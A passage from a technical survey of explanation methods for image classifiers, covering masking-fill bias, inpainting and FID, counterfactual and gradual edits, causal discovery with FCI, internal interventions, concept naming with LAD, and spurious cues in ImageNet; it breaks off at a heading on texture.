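LIME relies on randomly masked images, so any bias in those images affects its explanations. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight mask colours, such as black, white and pure red, and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, explanations made with different colours agreed only slightly more than random explanations would. For ViT-S, they agreed perfectly, but only because masking by dropping tokens involves no colour, so the agreement is not evidence that the explanations are right.

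In a second test, which gives better evidence, the researchers removed the top-ranked regions and counted how many labels changed. They tried four explanations for each network: its own, one from a network of the same design trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On ResNet-50, all four changed labels at about the same rate. On ViT-S, the network's own explanation changed the most labels, followed by the one from the network with a different seed, as one would hope.

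ResNet-50's explanations also became distinguishable from random ones after the researchers retrained it on pictures with half the patches blacked out. But the retrained network may rely on different parts than the original did, so explaining its decisions can't establish why the original chose "hummingbird".

### Where the bias stands in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has found a neutral fill for the masked parts of a picture. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 fills on ImageNet classifiers and found a trade-off. Fills that removed more information, measured by the fall in the network's raw scores, also produced pictures further from the training data, measured by the distance to the nearest training picture in the network's feature space. The classifiers still gave a confident label for most fills when the fill covered the whole picture. So in causal definitions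 that start from a blank picture, the "blank" is often evidence for some class.

The choice of fill also changed which explanation methods looked best on the deletion test. Picard and colleagues show that this happens even for a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values. Setting pixel i to zero changes the score by wᵢxᵢ, the weight times the pixel's value. Adding noise ξ to it changes the score by wᵢξ, which does not depend on the pixel's value. Suppose one pixel has weight 5 and value 0.1, and another has weight 1 and value 0.9. Zeroing makes the second look more important (0.9 against 0.5), while adding the same noise to both makes the first look five times as important. Both rankings are correct, because zeroing measures how much a pixel's value contributes to the score, while noise measures how sensitive the score is to a change in that pixel.

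Rankings on the insertion test were more stable, but this was because about 80% of the score accumulated while the pictures were still far from the training data. The test therefore partly gives higher scores to whichever pixels most quickly make a blank picture resemble the training data. ReX's best results came from insertion, so they deserve some of the same caution.

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) also found that removal tests on medical data depended on the fill, and no longer treated them as a meaningful measure of quality. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, switching the fill from blur to the mean colour reversed the sign of the difference between segment-based maps and random ones for one version of the detector.

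Transformers do not escape the bias if researchers black out pixels instead of dropping tokens. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a fine-tuned ViT correctly labelled "tumor". Masking irrelevant regions changed the label to "healthy", although the tumour was still in plain view. They measure the bias, as Jain and colleagues did, by comparing how often each class comes up before and after masking:

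bias = Σ q(c) ln(q(c)/p(c))

Here p(c) is the share of intact pictures that get class c, and q(c) is the share of masked ones. If a classifier labels half the scans "healthy" when they are intact and 80% when they are masked, the bias is about 0.19. The measure misses label changes that cancel out, so the bias would be zero if masking turned every "healthy" into "tumor" and every "tumor" into "healthy", in equal numbers.

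Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, a remedy that needs little computation. It leaves the classifier unchanged and corrects its raw scores z with a linear formula, Wz + b. They fit W and b so that masked pictures get the labels the classifier gave to the intact ones. MCal often reduced the measured bias more than retraining did, though retraining worked better on the brain scans. Filling the masked areas with the mean colour gave inconsistent results.

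MCal is attractive because it does not replace the classifier, but its training target is questionable for explanations. MCal is trained to predict the original label even when the mask covers the tumour itself, so it could hide a real effect of removing a part. It is also untested on anything like ImageNet, where W would have a million entries. Sridhar and colleagues warn that it may overfit when there are many classes.

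When a transformer's internals are accessible, the cleanest way to remove part of an image is still to leave out its tokens. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) does something similar with a model that answers questions about pictures. It blocks attention to the removed tokens, on the grounds that black pixels still carry information. It leaves inpainting out of its comparison because the results would depend on the inpainting model.

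### Inpainting and the Fréchet distance

The case for inpainting is that the edited picture still looks like a photograph. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* makes this argument against masks and blur, which tend to produce pictures unlike any in the dataset. OCCAM relies on the same argument, and Russo and colleagues support it by measuring the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between original and edited pictures, which was 0.76 on Broden and 1.20 on ImageNet-S. They conclude that confidence falls because the concepts were removed, not because of visual artefacts.

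FID compares two collections of pictures. A standard network called Inception converts every picture into a list of features, and each collection is then summarised by the mean μ of those features and their covariance Σ, which records how they vary together:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is zero if the two collections have the same mean and covariance, and low values are good. But the formula doesn't compare each edited picture with its own original. If someone shuffled a collection so that a different photograph replaced each original, FID would be exactly zero.

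FID also favours edits that change very little. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko et al., 2022) notes that methods which leave the original unchanged get a low FID, and introduces a different comparison to avoid this. Inpainting over a beak changes only a small part of a picture, so a smudge where the beak was would barely affect the score. The classifier under study might still respond to the smudge, because its features differ from those of the Inception network used to compute FID.

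The low FID values are also suspicious because some of OCCAM's edits delete an entire bird, and a set of photographs that has lost many of its main objects should differ from the original. If FID barely changes when whole objects are missing, it can't rule out much smaller artefacts.

Even a flawless inpainter can lead to the wrong answer, because it fills the hole with what usually belongs there. Picard and colleagues use the example of a classifier that relies on snow to recognise a husky. If the snow behind the dog is removed, the inpainter paints more snow, so the classifier's confidence stays high and the background looks unimportant. If the dog is removed instead, the inpainter extends the snow into the gap, which adds to the evidence the classifier uses. An inpainter could similarly restore a hummingbird's feeder if the tube or hook remains visible outside the mask.

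The choice of edit matters particularly when testing for shortcuts. A black mask tends to exaggerate the importance of whatever it covers, while an inpainter can hide a classifier's reliance on a background cue. Running both and looking at the edited images is an easy precaution, although agreement between them would not prove either right.

### Changing a property without deleting a region

Some questions are not about absence at all. Whether a classifier relies on an elephant's shape or its skin cannot be answered by removing the elephant. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, built a generator with separate components for an object's shape, its texture and the background. The shape component outputs a mask m, with 1 for the object and 0 for the background. A fixed rule then combines the mask with a texture t and a background b:

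picture = m × t + (1 − m) × b

Normally the shape, texture and background all receive the same class. To make a counterfactual picture, Sauer and Geiger give each one a different class, for example an ostrich's shape with a strawberry's texture on a diving background. They illustrate the problem with a classifier that labels this picture "strawberry". Changing one component while holding the other two fixed would show how much each one matters.

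Sauer and Geiger mainly used the pictures for training. Classifiers trained with them handled unfamiliar pictures better and lost only a little accuracy on the original task. The method is clearly limited as a tool for explanation, because it has no component for a beak or a wing, it assumes that the three-way division is right, and an ostrich with a strawberry's texture is at least as strange as an ostrich with a black patch.

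Augustin and colleagues instead use the classifier to determine what changes. Their method looks for a picture close to the original that the classifier confidently assigns to another chosen class. It uses a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. The method adds noise to the original, stopping halfway to pure noise, and then removes it. Each removal step steers the picture towards the target class and penalises distance from the original. For instance, the method turns a bowl of mashed potato into a bowl of guacamole.

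With an ordinary classifier, the nudges change the label but make almost no visible difference to the image. Augustin and colleagues therefore add a second network, trained to resist such changes, and follow its direction of change, limited to within 30 degrees of the first classifier's. This makes the pictures readable, but some of what they show may come from the second network or the diffusion model.

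Twenty people judged the changes meaningful in 62% of the pictures, compared with 48% and 39% for two older methods. They judged only 35% of the pictures realistic, compared with 52% for one of the older methods. The pictures can suggest what a classifier responds to. For example, when three networks turned buildings into churches or stupas, they mostly altered roofs and towers. But many things change at once, and a viewer still has to name them and guess which ones mattered.

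### Gradual edits and a significance test

Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, choose one named property and change it in small steps. In two of their four tests, an image editor follows a written instruction such as darkening a dog's fur. The editor makes two predictions of the noise to remove, e(c) with the instruction and e(∅) without it, and combines them:

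e = e(∅) + g × (e(c) − e(∅))

Raising the guidance scale g makes the edit stronger. Penzel and Denzler raise it from 1 to 15, run the classifier on each edited image and average how much its output changes per step. A score of 0.01 means the output changes by one percentage point per step on average.

Averaging over the steps of an edit, instead of comparing only its two ends, helps because an effect can reverse partway through. An age classifier might predict an older age for a young person as brown hair turns grey, then a young age again when the hair becomes platinum white. The predictions at the two ends would match even though hair colour had affected them in between.

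Random fluctuations can also produce a high score, so Penzel and Denzler shuffle the outputs 10,000 times and compare the real sequence's score with those of the shuffled sequences, at a significance level of 0.01. If the output changes smoothly with the property, neighbouring versions get similar outputs, so the steps between consecutive outputs are smaller in the real order than in almost any shuffled order.

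The first test used three networks that tell cats from dogs. One learned from ordinary pictures, one from dark cats and light dogs, and one from light cats and dark dogs. The table gives scores for one light-furred dog, then the average when the editor lightened the fur of all the dark cats in the test set.

| Training pictures | Dog, fur darkened | Dog, background darkened | Dark cats, fur lightened |
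|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0099 | 0.00060 | 0.0015 |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | 0.00006 | 0.0047 |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | 0.00013 | 0.0031 |

Darkening the dog's fur changed the label for both biased networks but not for the ordinary one. Darkening the background changed no labels. The editing method clearly found the planted cause, but the label changes show this better than the scores do, because the ordinary network's fur score on the single dog was only about 10% below the biased networks' scores. All six results for the dog were statistically significant, including the tiny effects of the background, so significance here indicates a systematic effect, not necessarily a large one.

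Comparing fur with background is also risky because the steps have no common unit. One step of the guidance scale may darken the fur much more than the background. Comparing networks on the same edited pictures avoids this problem.

A second test used skin photographs, and the planted cue was a colourful patch like those that often appear beside harmless moles in a public archive. Penzel and Denzler trained four architectures on data with patches in half the mole pictures, and again on data with none. They then blended five patches into each of ten melanoma photographs, varying the opacity from transparent to opaque. The biased networks scored between 0.0021 and 0.0053, and the unbiased ones between 0.00001 and 0.0006. As the patch became opaque, the biased ResNet18 on average switched from "melanoma" to the harmless class. This is the most convincing of the tests because the researchers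 controlled the edit exactly, without a generative model that could introduce other changes.

Penzel and Denzler also used the score to predict whether an edit would change a network's output. It was right 82% to 84% of the time for the biased cat-and-dog networks, while the best saliency method reached 68%. For the skin networks it was right 93% to 96% of the time, compared with at most 80% for the saliency methods. The comparison favors the score because it is calculated from the network's outputs during the edit and so measures the answer almost directly, whereas the saliency predictions were based on how much the maps changed.

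Penzel and Denzler trained eight architectures to recognise young faces and, after every round of training, tested how the networks reacted when one young person's hair was greyed. Networks pretrained on ImageNet reacted more strongly than those trained from scratch, and for one architecture the reaction rose and fell sharply even late in training, but these findings come from a single face. To test CLIP, they photographed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable, which changed the view of each toy without digital editing. CLIP matched each toy to its correct name best from the side and worst from the front or back.

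Gradual edits could show things that deletion does not, such as whether a smile matters separately from the face. But someone has to think of the property first, and the editor has to change only that property. Penzel and Denzler report cases in which the editor failed, and recommend inspecting the pictures. Someone inspecting them would notice if a dog had turned into a different dog, but would probably miss a faint change in texture across the whole picture.

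## Causal graphs over concepts and network features

Editing a photograph can change more than the editor intended. Researchers can avoid this by comparing a classifier's predictions across many unedited photographs annotated with what they show. They can also cut connections or remove features inside the network and check whether the predicted label changes.

### Features that occur together

Comparing unedited pictures is risky because features occur together. Suppose half the pictures in a collection contain a circle. Rectangles appear in 80% of the pictures with a circle and 20% of those without. A classifier ignores rectangles and outputs "yes" for 90% of pictures with a circle and 10% of those without. It will then output "yes" for 74% of the pictures that contain a rectangle and 26% of the others. Rectangles predict the output well, but drawing one on a picture would not change the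 output.

The circle is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate even though neither causes the other. Among pictures with a circle, the output is "yes" 90% of the time with or without a rectangle, so the rectangle and the output are independent given the circle. But this comparison requires a record of which pictures have circles.

### Causal discovery from predictions

Causal discovery algorithms use patterns of independence to work out which variables could be causing which. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) apply one of these algorithms, Fast Causal Inference (FCI), to classifiers. FCI allows for unmeasured common causes. They run it on human-readable features of many pictures, along with the classifier's prediction for each picture. The only background knowledge they add is that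 a prediction cannot cause a feature of the picture.

FCI starts with an edge between every pair of variables. It deletes an edge if the two variables are independent given some set of the others, then adds as many arrowheads as the remaining pattern justifies. An edge between a feature Z and the prediction Ŷ can take three forms:

| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z → Ŷ | Z is a cause of the prediction, perhaps through other variables |
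| Z ↔ Ŷ | Z is not a cause, but shares an unmeasured common cause with the prediction |
| Z ∘→ Ŷ | Z is a cause, or there is an unmeasured common cause, or both |
| No edge | Z and the prediction are independent given some set of measured features |

Sani and colleagues tested this on simulated pictures of bars, circles and rectangles. Vertical bars and circles made a "yes" label more likely. Circles and horizontal bars made rectangles more likely, and pictures with horizontal bars had fewer vertical bars. A ResNet18 network trained on the pictures reached 81% accuracy. The researchers then left circles out of the annotations. FCI still linked rectangles to the prediction by a two-headed arrow, and it marked vertical bars as a possible cause.

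The horizontal bars allowed FCI to determine that rectangles don't cause the output. Horizontal bars make rectangles more likely, so they would help predict the output if rectangles caused it. But among pictures that are alike in their vertical bars, horizontal bars don't predict the output. The association between rectangles and the output must therefore come from something unrecorded. (Sani and colleagues write that horizontal bars are independent of the label even when vertical bars aren't held fixed, but their own formulas relate the two kinds of bar.) With only rectangles and predictions, FCI could not have distinguished a cause from a confounded feature.

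### Wing shape and wing pattern

Sani and colleagues ran a test on bird photographs, each labeled with 312 yes-or-no attributes. They grouped the species into nine classes, such as sparrows, and condensed the attributes into 26, such as wing shape and back pattern. This left 3,538 pictures. A ResNet18 reached 86.57% accuracy on the test set. The researchers ran FCI on 50 random resamples of the data and counted how often it identified each attribute as a cause or possible cause of the prediction. It identified wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape most consistently.

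The method can in principle separate wing shape from wing pattern. Both occupy the same pixels, so masking the wing removes them together. The LIME and SHAP maps that Sani and colleagues made for comparison highlight much of the bird without distinguishing shape from pattern.

The bird result is weaker evidence than the simulation. The count combines definite causes with possible ones, which may not be causes. Species is a confounder because it determines the wings, bill and colours together. If the network relied only on some detail of the bill that the 26 attributes don't capture, its predictions would still correlate with wing shape. The analysis also seems to include the training pictures, on which the network was probably almost always right. If so, the graph may partly describe how the nine groups of birds differ rather than how the network tells them apart.

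Resampling shows that a result is stable, but not that it is correct. Sani and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth to check the graph against, and suggest testing it with realistic edits to images.

### Assumptions and missing annotations

FCI relies on the Markov condition: once a variable's direct causes are known, it is independent of everything except its effects. It also relies on faithfulness, meaning that independence in the data comes from the causal structure, not from effects that happen to cancel out. A beak that raised the score in side views and lowered it equally in front views could violate faithfulness. For classifiers, Sani and colleagues also assume that some function of readable features approximates the prediction, that no annotated feature completely determines another, and that there are no causal loops.

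In *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models*, Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2026) apply FCI to tabular data and note that effects can nearly cancel out in small samples. They treat the resulting graphs as candidate hypotheses, which is also the right way to read the bird graph.

The annotations do not have to be complete, but gaps limit what the graph can show. Suppose a classifier relies on feeders to recognise hummingbirds and nobody has annotated the feeders. The graph would not include the feeders, but long bills would still correlate with the prediction. If the other annotations happened to provide the right comparisons, as the horizontal bars did, FCI would draw a two-headed arrow between the bill and the prediction. Otherwise, it would mark the bill as a possible cause.

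Statistical tests also cannot detect the effect of a feature that never varies. If every bird in the collection has a visible beak, no test can link the beak's presence to the predictions, even if masking the beak would change every label.

Some researchers specify the causal graph themselves and use it to edit pictures. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a graph of facial concepts determines what else should change when one concept does, and an image generator makes the edit. Making someone older, for example, also makes grey hair and glasses more likely. In one example, a classifier labelled two people "young". Adding glasses changed neither label, but adding grey hair changed the man's. A language model chose the directions of the arrows in the graph, and Bjøru and colleagues have to assume that the concepts have no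 hidden common causes, an assumption FCI does not require.

Some concept graphs record only which concepts occur together, not what causes a prediction. For example, *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) links "sailboat" to a broader boat concept because the broader one is nearly always active wherever "sailboat" is.

### Cutting connections inside the network

An internal intervention leaves the picture intact and changes the network's computation. In a method presented in 2024, Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues, in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, cut or weaken the connections that leave a node and measure how the class score changes:

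effect of node j = score with its connections cut − score with them intact

In a convolutional network, a node is usually a channel, which is the output of one filter across the whole picture. Ahmad and colleagues build a graph for each class from the output backwards:

1. Cut each last-layer node's connection to the class output, one node at a time, and record the effect on many pictures of the class.
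2. Use a t-test with a threshold of 0.05 to select nodes with a significant average effect. Nodes whose removal lowers the score are "critical", and nodes whose removal raises it are "harmful".
3. Move back one layer. For each node there, cut all its connections to the critical nodes at once and repeat the test.
4. Continue to the first layer.

The graph contains the critical nodes and the connections between them. Weakening the connections by different amounts instead of cutting them hardly changed the result, and 98% to 100% of the nodes appeared in every run. In four ImageNet networks, accuracy on a class fell sharply after Ahmad and colleagues masked less than 20% of that class's critical neurons. Even half of a class's critical neurons made up at most 3.8% of a network's neurons on average.

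These are real interventions, so confounding between features in the pictures is much less of a concern than in causal discovery. The selection of nodes is less reliable. Even if none of the 512 channels in ResNet18's last convolutional layer had any average effect, about 26 would pass the t-test by chance, and the paper describes no correction for this. The masking test would also be stronger if it compared the results with masking the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

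The main example is an ImageNet photograph of a white wolf that ResNet18 labelled "Malamute", a breed of sled dog. Ahmad and colleagues mapped the responses of the top two nodes in the causal graph onto the picture. One map highlighted the head and the other the body. Maps from five other methods, including integrated gradients, were noisy or missed the animal's features.

"Head" and "body" are the researchers' descriptions of two heatmaps. A network that correctly recognised a wolf would probably use the same regions, so they don't explain why this one chose the dog. Ahmad and colleagues do not report cutting the two nodes to see whether the label became "white wolf", which would have tested the explanation directly. They say their method is for expert users and was not designed to produce concepts that others can interpret.

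*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) divides a network's response to one picture into several smaller circuits, each meant to represent one visual concept. It connects neurons according to how strongly they affect one another and how similar their content is.

### Language-Anchored Decomposition

Other methods begin with the names. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively*, trained a second network to reproduce a classifier's score as a sum of contributions from detected parts:

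score ≈ α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ + b

Here yᵢ is how strongly a detector responds to part i, αᵢ is the weight of that part in each picture, and b is a constant. Many sets of weights can produce the same score, and Chen and colleagues found that the second network tended to rely on very few parts unless they constrained it. A close match to the classifier's score therefore doesn't show that the classifier uses the parts in that way.

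Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), which Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, published in July 2026, connects names to the classifier's own features. It has four steps:

1. A language model proposes 25 short visual phrases for a class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat.
2. A program draws a small red circle at each of 49 positions in a picture. CLIP, the model that matches pictures to text, scores how well each circled version fits each phrase.
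3. The classifier also produces a list of feature values for each of the 49 positions. LAD approximates these values as A ≈ SWᵀ. A contains the feature values and S contains CLIP's scores, which stay fixed. LAD learns only W, which gives each phrase its own pattern of feature values.
4. For a new picture, LAD keeps W fixed and calculates how much of each pattern best reproduces the classifier's features at each position. These amounts form a heatmap for each phrase.

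These steps only reconstruct the classifier's features, including any that have no influence on the label, and none of them is an intervention. LAD's percentage for each phrase is that phrase's share of the reconstruction, so a phrase could rank high without affecting the decision.

A close reconstruction can also change the label, because a small error in a feature matters a lot if the classifier gives that feature a large weight. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) show this with CRAFT, an earlier method that finds patterns without naming them. When they replaced the features of correctly labelled "train" pictures with CRAFT's reconstructions, only 40% of the pictures kept the right label. FACE avoids this by penalising reconstructions that change the classifier's predictions.

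When Akash and colleagues test LAD, they intervene on the internal features rather than the picture. Their deletion and insertion tests work like those for pixel rankings, except that they remove or restore patterns in the features and track accuracy. A higher score is better on both tests. The table gives results for a ResNet34 on 500 ImageNet classes. ICE is another method that finds unnamed patterns.

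| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Labels kept after reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACE | 0.939 | 0.952 | 99.8% |
| LAD | 0.902 | 0.973 | 100% |
| CRAFT | 0.808 | 0.918 | 97.6% |
| ICE | 0.545 | 0.907 | 99.7% |
| LAD with learned scores instead of CLIP's | 0.507 | 0.942 | 100% |

LAD did best on insertion and FACE on deletion. When Akash and colleagues replaced CLIP's scores with learned ones, the reconstruction still kept every label, but the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that language steers LAD towards patterns the classifier uses.

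The tests show that the patterns matter, but not that the names are right. If someone swapped the names "whiskers" and "green eyes" after fitting, every score would stay the same, because the tests use only the patterns. Fitting LAD with phrases from an unrelated class would be a useful control. If the deletion score stayed high, the meaning of the phrases could not explain it.

On a vision transformer, LAD scored 0.98 on insertion but only 0.02 on deletion. This transformer's final layer uses a separate summary token, which the test left intact, so removing concepts from the other tokens hardly affected the label. The high insertion score probably has the same cause. The heatmaps were also poor, and the one for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head and outline. On photographs of skin lesions, LAD's deletion score was 0.418. The named concepts lay mostly around the edges of the lesions,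 so removing them left the colours and textures inside, which matter for diagnosis, largely untouched.

### Comparison with removing parts from the picture

| Method | Access needed | What counts as a cause | What connects the name to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing named parts from the picture | Outputs for edited pictures | A part whose removal lowers confidence in this picture | The outline of the removed part |
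| Causal discovery (Sani and colleagues) | Predictions for annotated pictures | A feature linked to predictions across pictures in a way that common causes cannot explain | A statistical link between annotations and predictions |
| Cutting connections (Ahmad and colleagues) | Weights and internal activations | A node that significantly changes the class score, on average over many pictures | A person's reading of a heatmap |
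| LAD | Internal features and the final layer | A pattern whose removal from the features changes labels | CLIP's scores, through the fitted patterns |

Causal discovery and connection cutting find tendencies across pictures, whereas the Halpern–Pearl definition concerns the causes of one label. Causal discovery starts with clearly named concepts and has to infer which are causes, while cutting connections establishes causes directly but requires people to name the features.

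*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) compared editing pictures with editing the internal features of a network that recognises 70 families of aircraft. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a learned set, in this case of 8,192. Sharma chose eight features that seemed to represent parts such as landing gear or cabin windows, and took the 50 picture patches that activated each one most.

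Blurring a patch and its neighbours, at most about 18% of the picture, changed the label in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random region of the same kind. Setting the matching feature to zero everywhere in the picture changed no labels and lowered the raw class score by 0.098 on average, compared with 4.503 for blurring.

These results are compatible because blurring removes everything in the region, whereas zeroing removes one feature and leaves others that may carry the same evidence. A part of the picture can therefore matter a lot even if the internal feature named after it matters little by itself. The names are also approximate, since one feature that Sharma associated with rear landing gear also responded to engines.

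The place where a feature is most active can also be misleading. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a feature in a CLIP transformer that was most active on a patch of background floor. Someone naming it after that patch would have called it "floor", but they traced its activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture and named it "despair". Such mismatches can occur because transformers mix information from across the whole picture. In one late layer, about 14% of the 100 features they inspected had one.

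## Shortcuts in ImageNet: accompanying objects, backgrounds, texture and frequency

Some shortcuts in ImageNet are objects that can be named and outlined, such as a bird feeder. An explanation can include the feeder if its list of concepts extends beyond the bird. Other shortcuts are spread across the object or the image, as texture is across an animal and camera traces are across a photograph. A list of parts reveals less about these because they are harder to outline.

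### Objects that accompany the class

Neuhaus and colleagues searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for objects that can trigger a label on their own. They began with the score that a network's last layer computes for a class:

score(x) = Σ wⱼφⱼ(x) + b

Here φⱼ(x) is the strength of internal feature j in picture x, wⱼ is that feature's weight for the class, and b is a constant. For each class, principal component analysis of the products wⱼφⱼ(x) from all the training pictures finds the directions in which the pictures differ most. This splits the score into a constant plus one contribution αₗ(x) for each direction l. In the hummingbird class, one of these contributions is largest for pictures that show a feeder.

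To see what a direction represents, the researchers started with a plain grey image and changed its pixels, within a limit, to make αₗ as large as possible. For the feeder direction, the resulting image showed a feeder and no bird. This step needs an adversarially robust network, which is one trained to resist tiny changes designed to fool it, because an ordinary network would produce only meaningless noise.

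A researcher then spent about 13 hours inspecting ten directions for each class. The researcher classed a direction as spurious if the generated picture mostly showed something outside the class, the five training pictures with the highest αₗ all showed the same thing, and Grad-CAM heatmaps lay mostly off the labelled object. A second person removed doubtful cases, which left 322 spurious features in 233 classes. For example, graffiti counted towards "freight car" and eucalyptus plants towards "koala".

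An earlier search, for the Salient ImageNet dataset, used looser criteria and found more features (630 in 357 classes) but missed the feeder. It examined the five most influential neurons for each class, and these often responded to very similar pictures.

### When the cue alone is enough

A feeder may only increase a classifier's confidence in a bird it already recognises. It may also be harmful, if the classifier outputs "hummingbird" from the feeder alone, which makes the feeder a sufficient set.

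Removing the feeder from a photograph of a hummingbird can't reliably reveal the harmful case, in which the feeder alone is enough for the classifier to predict "hummingbird". If the bird alone is also enough, the confidence may hardly change. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore tested classifiers on real photographs that show the cue without the object, such as a feeder with no hummingbird. This also avoids the artefacts of masking.

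Harmful cues can lead a classifier to assign a class to pictures that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, as when it labels graffiti "freight car". ImageNet's test set is unlikely to reveal this error, since its pictures are supposed to show an object from one of the classes. A cue can also make a classifier mislabel an object that does belong to one of the classes. Water jets appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so classifiers label many fountains "fireboat". They also label some photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", even though "bee" is an ImageNet class.

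### Spurious ImageNet and SpuFix

To measure this dependence, Neuhaus and colleagues built Spurious ImageNet, a dataset of 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. They ranked the 9 million photographs in the public OpenImages collection by αₗ and selected from the top of the list. They kept a photograph only if two people agreed that it showed the cue and not the object, and at least two of four classifiers gave it the class label.

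A classifier's score for a class is the area under the curve (AUC) for separating these photographs from ImageNet test pictures of the class. For the feeder, the score is the probability that a random test picture of a hummingbird gets a higher "hummingbird" confidence than a random photograph of a feeder alone. A classifier that ignored feeders should score close to 1, and one that could not distinguish the two kinds of picture would score 0.5. The table gives averages over the 100 classes, before and after a correction called SpuFix. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes.

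| Classifier | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC | Mean AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | ImageNet-1k | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-1k | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1k | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B, then 1k | 88.2% | 0.912 | 0.914 |

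Training on ImageNet-21k helps, probably in part because that dataset has separate classes for some of the cues, such as flags and bird feeders. But cues still strongly affected "flagpole" and "bookshop". For "bookshop", the cue was ordinary storefronts.

The researchers kept only photographs that had already misled at least two of four classifiers, so these scores do not measure how often a feeder misleads a classifier in everyday use. The robust ResNet50 was one of the four, so its low score partly reflects this selection. The scores are more useful for comparing networks that were not used to choose the photographs.

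SpuFix needs no retraining or new labels. It subtracts the positive contributions of the spurious directions from the class score:

corrected score = score(x) − Σ max(αₗ(x), 0)

To correct a different network, SpuFix finds the direction in that network's features that varies most closely with αₗ across the class's training images, then removes that direction's positive contribution in the same way.

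The robust ResNet50 improved the most, partly because the researchers chose the test photographs for their high αₗ in that network, and SpuFix removes exactly that quantity. The gains in other networks are small, but they are better evidence that the method transfers. The correction lowered the robust network's accuracy by 0.6 percentage points and that of the others by at most 0.1. Neuhaus and colleagues don't regard all the new errors as a loss, because in classes such as "puck" the object often lies outside the cropped test picture, so the network could only have used the surroundings to label it correctly.

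Generated pictures also expose such cues. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes pictures that clearly show one ImageNet class plus an object from outside the 1,000 classes. The added object led classifiers, including the large transformer ViT-L/16, to choose a class that was not in the picture.

### Backgrounds

Backgrounds have names, such as "water" or "grass", but they are harder to test than feeders because every photograph has one. *Noise or Signal* (2020), an early and influential study, measured their effect using ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. The researchers pasted objects onto backgrounds from the same class or from random classes. The "background gap" is how much lower accuracy is with backgrounds from random classes. Both sets contain pasted objects, so pasting artefacts should largely cancel out. Models could also predict the class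 from backgrounds alone.

More recent work suggests that a drop in accuracy can exaggerate the role of the background. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) re-examined CounterAnimals, a benchmark that divides animal photographs into an easy set and a hard set meant to have unusual backgrounds. They grouped similar patches of each picture, blocked a CLIP model's attention to one group at a time and measured how far the match between picture and label fell. They then compared the resulting map with an outline of the animal to attribute each error to the animal or the background.

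The model mislabelled 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set, but the background accounted for only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors. Background errors therefore affected about 2.0% of the easy pictures and 3.4% of the hard ones, which explains roughly 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points between the two error rates. Most of the errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar labelled "cheetah". But this count leaves out correct labels that depend on the background. For example, CLIP correctly labelled a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, by relying on the water.

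Agarwal and colleagues then used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings each, such as a beach or a kitchen. The same CLIP model's accuracy fell by 24 percentage points on average. It barely changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others. The share of errors due to the background rose to 15.6%, so most errors again had other causes. The editor may have caused some of the drop in accuracy, since it could have altered the objects as well as their surroundings.

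Shrinking the object had a stronger effect. Across 18 CLIP-type models, the background's share of errors roughly doubled in most cases, reaching 33% for one of the largest models and 51% for a small one that divides the picture into coarse patches. A model would plausibly rely on the surroundings when the object is tiny, but the method may overstate the effect because it also works on patches, and a patch that contains a tiny object is mostly background.

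Agarwal and colleagues conclude that carefully selected training data reduces reliance on backgrounds. Their evidence is mixed, since the small model with the 51% share was trained on one of these selected datasets.

A cleaner comparison needs pictures with no meaningful background. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses cut-out objects on black, white or noise backgrounds as controls. The noise has no recognisable content, but its balance of coarse and fine variation is similar to that of a natural photograph, so it is less likely than a flat colour to act as a cue itself. The paper reports that recognition declines steadily with semantic distance.

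### Texture

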